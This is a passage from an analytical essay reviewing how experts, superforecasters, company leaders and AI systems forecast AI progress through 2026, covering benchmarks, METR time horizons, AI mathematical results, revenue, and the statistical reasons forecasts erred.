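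The panel's members were much less optimistic about FrontierMath than AI Digest's respondents had been. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected models to nearly solve the benchmark by the end of 2030.

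So people who came to the AI Digest survey through X did better on this question than most of an expert panel that answered months later. This may be partly because the survey started from OpenAI's high measurement of o3. But a forecaster who started from Epoch AI's 18.7% and expected less than 32% by the end of 2026 was still predicting slow progress on a benchmark where the best score had been 2% a year before.

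The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The difference between experts and superforecasters as groups was smaller than the differences among the superforecasters, a quarter of whom expected at least 60% by 2030.

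A reader commenting on those results pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2's 33% meant five. On such a small test, luck raises the highest score among the models. If ten models each had a 20% chance of solving each problem, and all the attempts were independent, each model would solve three on average, but there would be an 83% chance that at least one of them solved five or more. Todd gives a higher best score of 53% by the end of 2025. If the set was the same size, that is eight problems, and the chance that any of the ten models would solve that many is only about 4%, so luck is a poor explanation of that score, though it might explain the 33%.

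### A forecast for December, nearly reached in May

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on the tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a given level. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

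Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

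The superforecasters' median had the time horizon growing from 1.5 hours to 3.5 in 8.4 months, which implied a doubling about every seven months. They may have applied a reasonable rate to an outdated starting point. Doubling every seven months from the Mythos figure would give about 6.7 hours by the end of December. Todd had predicted 6 hours and in October thought that was on track.

For eight-hour tasks, the median superforecaster expected models to reach the 80% level in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected less from AI than experts did, but here they expected more.

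They had also raised their estimates of AI's importance. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated its likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. As with the AI Impacts surveys, a shift by a whole group in one direction suggests that events had outpaced the group's earlier expectations.

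Their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were still cautious. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050.

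### Todd's scorecard and AI 2027

Many of Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of believing company hype. The article included several informal estimates for the end of 2026. By October 2026, Todd judged about three of them to be on track and three or four too low. On the panel's questions, three results were within Todd's ranges or on course to be, while the results for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far above them. Todd attributed the low forecasts partly to doubting that a recent speed-up in progress would last.

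Revenue was the only question where Todd's forecast might have been too high. The median forecast was that the leading companies would make $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

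Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This scoring is biased towards finding underestimation, because several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 and could not yet be shown to be too high.

Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and other researchers published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and AI's abilities then grow very quickly. Todd says events have moved at 70–90% of the story's pace. Over the 18 months to October 2026, that would put the world two to five months behind the story.

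Falling behind schedule does not make the story a bad forecast, because it described the course of events its writers thought most likely, and they expected a later date on average. The most likely date can come before the median when long delays are possible. If someone gives a 30% chance to 2027, 15% to each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the remaining 40% over the following decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

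On some measures, events have moved faster than the story. The largest AI company in the story is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had moved only slightly earlier. Three months later, they changed their minds considerably after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the story.

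Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters all came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The revision depends on a very uncertain estimate of the pace of progress, as METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

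### Thirty years early in mathematics

AI Impacts ran its survey for the fourth time in December 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Todd reports that the median estimate among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and only one had been solved by people by 2026. The previous survey's answer of 27 years had pointed to about 2050, so the researchers' estimate moved about four years further away in the year before models began to advance rapidly in mathematics.

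On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

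The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It is the most famous of the seven problems and concerns the function that begins

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. Apart from some simple exceptions at negative even numbers, the hypothesis places every *s* for which ζ(*s*) = 0 on the line where the real part of *s* is ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports.

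Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Within a day, mathematicians and programmers who work with Lean confirmed that it was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several different programs checked the logic.

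The survey's median date was therefore about 28 years too late. That is the largest error in any of these surveys, although a median does not show how likely the researchers thought an early solution was. Todd gave such a result only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or give substantial help with one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance was the same each year. The forecast was too low, but it was less wrong than a date of 2054, and the question was also easier to satisfy because substantial help was enough. Panellists who gave higher chances often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was another of the few people to expect such results. When he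 predicted them in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Help from mathematicians cannot account for the whole jump in ability. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and often redirected it, so one could argue that the survey's milestone remains unmet because people guided the systems. But in October OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt and many without such guidance, according to reporting collected in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026).

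Some of the mathematicians best placed to judge those results were astonished. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short responses from mathematicians in the days after the release. Tim Santens described one of the theorems as something he had "thought was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems both used a technique from his own work. Astonished people may be more likely to write in, so the collection can't show what most mathematicians felt. But Sauer's example shows that a system can surprise an expert by using a technique the expert already knows well.

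The change was also fast. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years earlier people had mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the Olympiad gold medals.

All these results probably depend on the same advances, so there are far fewer independent surprises than results. They are still strong evidence against the view that AI was safely far from solving a Millennium problem. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved such problems. He complains that people now respond to each success by naming something AI has not yet done, as commentators did after Deep Blue.

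### Company leaders' dates

Company leaders made some of the best-known predictions that AI would advance faster than it did. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In March Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk had predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger grades all three predictions as misses. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true.

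This looks much worse than Todd's judgement that leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Both can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a complete miss on a list of hits and misses but a fairly small error in timing. Todd suggests that if leaders say something will happen in six months, it will usually take six to eighteen months. For Amodei's prediction about code, that gives a date between September 2025 and September 2026.

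The result also depends on whose code is counted. AI can write almost all of a software company's code long before it does the same for most programmers, and Amodei's short prediction did not distinguish between the two. AI Forecast Ledger also selects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones. Its one success came from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16%.

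Outside forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue, but in October 2026 OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections (news item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026).

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Some people overestimated the effect of AI on work they had just done themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

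Before starting, the programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Outside experts overestimated the benefit even more, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

The trial covered a narrow group of programmers, who had worked on these projects for an average of five years and so often knew the answer already. The projects also had high standards that AI-written code did not always meet. The result does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, or that the models could not do useful work.

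METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later in 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though the uncertainty range for both estimates included zero. Both estimates probably understated the time saved, because many participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and those are likely the tasks where AI helps most. METR therefore thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but could no longer measure by how much with that design.

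The first trial is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI is helping them, but it is poor evidence of what AI could do a year later.

### More code than software

Even when programmers do produce more, the result may not reach users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. *The Wire* points to a news report of similar findings, in which the extra code piled up waiting for people to review it.

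Bad code is not necessarily the cause. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they submitted doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise.

A simple calculation shows how a large gain in one step can become a small gain overall. Suppose writing code takes up a share *f* of the work behind each release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a rise of 180%, and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases grows by a factor of

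1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/2.8).

For this to equal 1.3, *f* has to be about 0.36. The two findings would therefore be consistent if writing code were 36% of the work, and reviewing, testing and deciding what to build were the other 64%. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). The studies did not measure *f*, and some of the extra coding activity may have been worthless, but a forecaster who looked only at how fast AI writes code would greatly overestimate the increase in releases.

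### Ability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a general argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three processes that happen at different speeds: the invention of better AI methods, the development of products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption is usually the slowest because people have to learn new skills, organisations have to change how they work, and laws may have to change. It is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

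Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and trained people to work in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, even if its abilities improve quickly. They also doubt that test scores are a good measure of usefulness, since a lawyer's job involves much more than answering bar exam questions.

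The studies of programmers and the absence of large effects on GDP and employment fit this view, but revenue fits it less well. AI Digest's respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned, even though they were among those most confident of rapid progress. Customers were evidently adopting AI faster than those forecasters expected. But revenue shows how much people pay for AI, which can grow long before they have reorganised their work enough to benefit much from it.

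In mathematics the delay was much shorter. Nobody had to redesign a workplace, obtain a licence or accept legal responsibility before the Riemann hypothesis counted as proved, and the checks took about a day. But mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and written versions of Alpöge's were more than 250,000 pages long. According to Torres, Aaronson expected that extracting its ideas would take years.

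Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with AI 2027 is about whether AI will also take over the slow steps. If AI only writes code, the other 64% of the work in the example limits what it can achieve. If it can also review and test the code and decide what to build, that limit largely disappears. In AI 2027 this happens first inside the AI companies, which can use a new system for their own research without waiting for customers or regulators.

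## Why forecasts of AI capability err, and what corrects them

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions, but in 2025 and 2026 their largest errors were underestimates, especially of AI's mathematical ability and revenue. Proposed explanations include how people handle numbers, what forecasters knew, and how sounding too optimistic might have hurt them. Several forecasters have publicly reviewed their own mistakes, so some of these explanations can be checked.

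### Guessing at exponential growth

Most people are bad at estimating exponential growth in their heads. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports an experiment with 227 Swiss university students, none of them in fields such as mathematics or physics. The students had to estimate, without a calculator, how many people would be infected after 30 days in a country that started with 974 infections. One group was told that infections grew by 26% a day and the other that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The right answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second.

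The first group answered as if the outbreak had lasted 12 days (974 × 1.26¹² ≈ 15,600), and the second as if it had lasted 24 (974 × 2⁸ ≈ 249,000). Most of the students knew about the bias, since 83% of the first group and 91% of the second thought that other people's answers would be too low, but this did not keep their own answers from being too low.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. In another experiment, all participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and predicted the total 15 days later. Those who worked it out in five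 steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed it in one step.

This bias probably affects the public more than it affects forecasters who use calculators and graphs. The superforecasters who predicted METR's time horizon in spring 2026 had allowed for exponential growth, and their forecast looked low mainly because it started from an old figure. The bias should have made people underestimate computing power, the best-known exponential trend in technology, but the Metaculus forecasters overestimated it.

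### From 2% to 10%, and then?

Test scores tend to follow an S-curve rather than grow exponentially for long, because they can't exceed 100%. A test usually has a few easy questions, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, so a model that improves steadily gains slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A forecaster who has seen only the slow beginning may extend it as a straight line and underestimate the scores that follow.

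Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 10% in a year. A straight line adds another 8 points and gives 18% for the following year. The alternative is to convert each score into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and assume that the odds grow by the same factor every year:

- At 2%, the odds are 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204.
- At 10%, they are 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.111.
- They have grown by a factor of 0.111/0.0204 ≈ 5.44.
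- A year later, they would be 0.111 × 5.44 ≈ 0.605.
- As a score, that is 0.605/(1 + 0.605) ≈ 38%.

Todd made the straight-line mistake in forecasts from early 2025. In a review of them, Todd explains not having fully appreciated that, on such a curve, a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20% and much larger than one from 10% to 12%.

A little direct evidence supports using odds. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap between two models on MMLU corresponded to a gap on MMLU-Pro that was 0.98 times as large in log-odds and 1.31 times as large in percentage points. Six models are very few, and Costa does not conclude that odds are the only correct scale.

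Extending the odds is also riskier than extending a straight line. If progress stops and the score stays at 10%, the straight-line forecast is 8 points too high and the odds forecast is 28 points too high. If the odds grow by only the square root of the earlier factor (5.44^½ ≈ 2.33), the score reaches 21%, much closer to the straight-line forecast. The odds forecast also depends heavily on luck in the first score. On a test of 100 questions, 2% means two right answers. The same method would have forecast 55% if the model had got one right, and 29% if it had got three.

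Errors in a test's answer key distort forecasts most when scores are high. If a tenth of the questions have wrong official answers, even a perfect model will score only about 90%. A forecaster who knows this can replace the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), with *p*/(0.9 − *p*), where *p* is the score.

| Year | Straight line | Odds grow by a constant factor | The same, with a ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
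| 1 (known) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 (known) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 38% | 37% |
| 4 | 26% | 77% | 71% |
| 5 | 34% | 95% | 86% |

The ceiling hardly matters in year 3, but by year 5 a forecaster who ignores it predicts a score that no model can reach.

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that the SWE-bench Verified score would reach 88% in 2025, but it reached 80.9%. Some respondents had argued that benchmark scores follow an S-curve and usually climb quickly to the top once they reach the steep part. The median forecast implied that the odds of solving a task would grow by a factor of 2.9 over the year, but they grew by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI calls the result slightly puzzling. It doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, because other analyses put the error rate at between 5% and 10%.

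Straight-line extrapolation does not fully explain why forecasts for FrontierMath were too low. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose from 18.7% to 40.7% in 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 63% for the end of 2026, and multiplying the odds by the same factor again gives 67%. The two methods barely differ in the middle of the range, and both would have been too low because neither allows for progress speeding up. The score had reached 94% by September 2026.

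### Old figures and secret ones

A forecaster can have the right growth rate and still go wrong by applying it to an old number. A three-month-old figure is 26% below the current value if the quantity doubles every seven months, and 41% below if it doubles every four. Old starting points contributed to the low forecasts for METR's time horizon and for revenue, though many of AI Digest's respondents also assumed that revenue would only double or triple in a year. Forecasts of training costs in the 2022 tournament had the same problem. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the median superforecaster put the cost of a leading training run in 2024 at $35 million, although Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million.

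Companies also have unpublished results. One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The other participants may have been forecasting a number that already existed.

Secrecy does not necessarily make forecasts too low. If companies always publish results six months after they get them, the public record rises at the same rate as the private one, only later. Anyone who extends the public record will then predict the next published scores correctly. They will go wrong if the delay changes, or if they treat what companies have announced as the limit of what AI can do.

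### Expecting things to slow down

In early 2025, Todd doubted that AI's recent speed-up would last, so many of Todd's forecasts ended up halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one. Those forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

Expecting a return to the old trend is often reasonable, because an unusually good year may be partly luck. But a single number is a poor way to express that doubt. If the old trend leads to a score of 20% and the new one to 60%, a forecast of 40% will be badly wrong whichever continues. It would be better to put about half of the probability near each score. Expecting a return to the old trend also can't explain the misses of 2022, because the forecasters who expected 12.7% on MATH had not yet seen a faster trend to distrust.

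Experienced forecasters have a more general reason to expect slow change. They start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before, and in politics and most technologies the base rate for dramatic change is low. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that the rule "things change more slowly than you think" works well for short-term questions but may mislead forecasters on longer ones. In the 2022 tournament, the rule would have improved the forecasts for green hydrogen and carbon capture but worsened those for AI.

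The Millennium Prize problems show how a base rate can fail. People solved one of the seven in 26 years, a rate of about 4% a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Someone who knew the history of the prizes but nothing about AI would have given almost the same number. The base rate reflected how fast mathematicians work, but by then AI was also working on the problems.

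Superforecasters do not always lean towards slow change, however, as the LEAP panel's forecasts for eight-hour software tasks showed.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

Another common mistake is to assume that whatever people find difficult will be difficult for AI. This assumption probably contributed to the low forecasts for Cybench and theorem-proving. Todd's low estimate for the Millennium problems came partly from expecting a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

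The assumption that tasks are as hard for AI as they are for people also produces forecasts that are too high when people find a task easy, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests by the end of the year. In August, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this ought to be very easy and that every component seemed to exist, but still could not find a clear case of an AI doing it.

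The idea that forecasters judge difficulty by human standards therefore fits the mixed record better than the idea that they are generally pessimistic. It explains why forecasts were too low for mathematics and too high for driving. But it gives no way to calculate how many years off they were, and it doesn't explain the revenue error.

### Money, and one wrong number

More computing power makes better models, so a forecaster who underestimates spending will probably underestimate AI capabilities as well. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters of 2022 expected spending on training to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts expected 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over six years, growth of 11% a year would not quite double spending, while 34% would multiply it by nearly 6 and 91% by about 49.

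Yet a forecast can get spending right and still be decades off. In 2020 Cotra published a forecast called Biological Anchors, which used the computing power of the human brain as one guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and when a company could afford it. The central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was about right on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. The large error was in algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Cotra assumed 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%.

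Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this made a huge difference. Effective computing power is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra's assumptions had it growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. If human-level AI requires twelve orders of magnitude more of it than was available at the start, the wait is

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

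at the slower rate and

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The 30% figure came mostly from a single paper about AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. According to the paper, the computing needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate for several reasons, including a suspicion that progress is fastest on narrow tasks with clear tests. But researchers had already found most of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, and far more remained to be found at the frontier. Cotra had written that this part of the model had received the least thought.

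### The cost of sounding excitable

A forecaster who predicts too much progress may look gullible, while one who predicts too little usually just looks cautious. Some readers accused Todd of believing company hype. People whose judgement Cotra respected said Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were probably somewhat too bullish, but several of the milestones then came early. One critic complained that the name *AI 2027* would make its creators lose their credibility when 2027 came.

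These stories show that the pressure exists, but it is much harder to establish that it changes anyone's numbers. A reader of the Astral Codex Ten review suggested that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other assumption to keep the final date respectable. That is possible, but nobody can check it.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from Hypermind, a forecasting site that paid its forecasters for accuracy. Most of them had no reputation in AI to protect, yet their forecasts were among the worst underestimates on record. Company leaders face the opposite pressure, because investors and recruits like to hear that success is near.

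### Starting from a trend and leaving room

The simplest correction is to start with the measured trend and require a reason for departing from it. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that extended the trend. Using a trend well means starting from the latest result, choosing a suitable scale and checking the limits of the test. For example, some of AI Digest's respondents predicted scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, although 1.82 is roughly the highest average its tasks allow.

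Extrapolating a trend does not predict a jump like the one on MATH in June 2022, so the forecast range has to be wide, especially at the top. In 2022 Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts both had a median forecast of about 80% for the best MATH score in 2024. Steinhardt gave a 5% chance to a score above 97.5%, while the experts gave the same chance to a score above 95%. A year later the Metaculus forecast, made with more information, put the chance of exceeding Steinhardt's limit at 7% and the experts' at 15%. Steinhardt credited the wider range to practice, since most beginners do not realise how wide a 95% range has to be.

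The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini also worried about overconfidence. After meeting many people with very confident opinions about the future of AI, he wrote *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), which invited readers to commit to numerical forecasts. When he reviewed their forecasts in 2025, he found that the ranges had been too narrow.

The penalty for forecasting a wide range is smaller than people may expect. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a sudden jump a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If there is no jump, the second scores lower by ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.095, but if there is one, the second scores higher by ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 2.3. The second forecaster therefore does better on average as long as jumps happen more than about 4% of the time.

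Listing the possible sources of improvement helps forecasters decide how much progress to allow for. Steinhardt made such a list for the MATH benchmark in 2022 and thought it easy to imagine the items adding a total of 14 points over the next year. The score rose by more than 19. He had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, but most did, and he had left out the effect of training on more data.

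Steinhardt thought part of the gain came from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, written out line by line. Researchers had done this only to make the steps easier to separate, but similar training had earlier raised a model's score on another mathematics test from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt had also not considered that some things might get worse. The new system had trained on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Any list of such factors is bound to be incomplete, so he concluded that forecasters should include an entry for "other".

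### Pooling, scoring and separate forecasts

Combining many people's forecasts cancels out their individual mistakes, as it did in the 2022 tournament, but not the mistakes they share. If half of the variance in people's errors is shared, the average of a hundred forecasts has a typical error 71% as large as one person's (√(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 0.71), and adding thousands more people barely reduces it. This may be why larger crowds did not improve the Metaculus forecasts that Open Philanthropy (2023) scored.

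The accuracy of a pooled forecast also depends on who is in the pool. In a Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best forecasting programs almost tied with a team of ten professional forecasters, finishing 0.26 points per question behind. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Public scoring lets forecasters see which mistakes they are making. Todd had corrected both the straight-line error and the expectation of a slowdown by the end of 2025, and judged later forecasts to be more accurate. The AI 2027 team made many specific claims in its story partly so that it could check them, and did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026). These cases are encouraging, but people who publish reviews of their own forecasts are probably more careful than average to begin with. *Artificial General Intelligence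 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that few forecasts about advanced AI have come due, and recommends that institutions independent of the AI companies test the most influential models.

Forecasts of what AI can do should also be separate from forecasts of its effects. AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark results more accurately than revenue or public concern. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for effects, and that researchers should collect more of it.

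### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 AI systems could do much of this work themselves. They could search for news, break a question into smaller ones, estimate base rates and combine the answers of several models. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of general questions. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

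Superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard the newer questions are. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, has published further objections. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters note that many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. *Not So Fast* adds that nobody has established whether the best systems produce their own forecasts or largely repeat market prices.

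The Metaculus contests avoid the first problem because people and programs answer the same new questions. The programs' team was 20 points per question behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer. Wilson calculates that the last gap is far too small to show that either side was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every program. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster, reversed his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He had begun working with a company that makes such systems, but the contest results support him.

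This skill has not yet carried over to forecasting AI. The best AI systems were among the forecasters who gave a 5% chance to a Millennium problem being solved in 2026, and Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One event forecast at 5% proves little, and some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is any special problem. But *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI forecasts about science in general. It tested AI systems on advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including new records on AI benchmarks, and controlled what they could know about each advance beforehand.

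A likely reason is that AI forecasters share the weaknesses of human ones. They learned from text written when AI was weaker, use the same base rates and public data, and cannot see companies' unpublished results. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how good models will be if spending doubles, than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect AI forecasters to improve gradually, but in November 2026 they still thought the best superforecasters were ahead.

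### Why not raise every forecast?

Forecasts of AI have often been too low, but raising every forecast to compensate can make accuracy worse. In December 2024 Cotra predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and, according to a review on Planned Obsolescence, overestimated nearly all of them, so raising the predictions would have made most of them less accurate. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a large jump about a week after the forecast.

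A year later, Cotra's forecast erred in the opposite direction. The median forecast for the longest software task a model would complete half the time by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from just under five. By early March, that already looked much too low. Correcting for the errors in Cotra's 2025 benchmark forecasts would have lowered the 2026 forecast when it needed to go up.

Other forecasters had already learned from earlier surprises. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 and most of AI Digest's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were fairly close to the results, so raising them would have corrected for those surprises twice.

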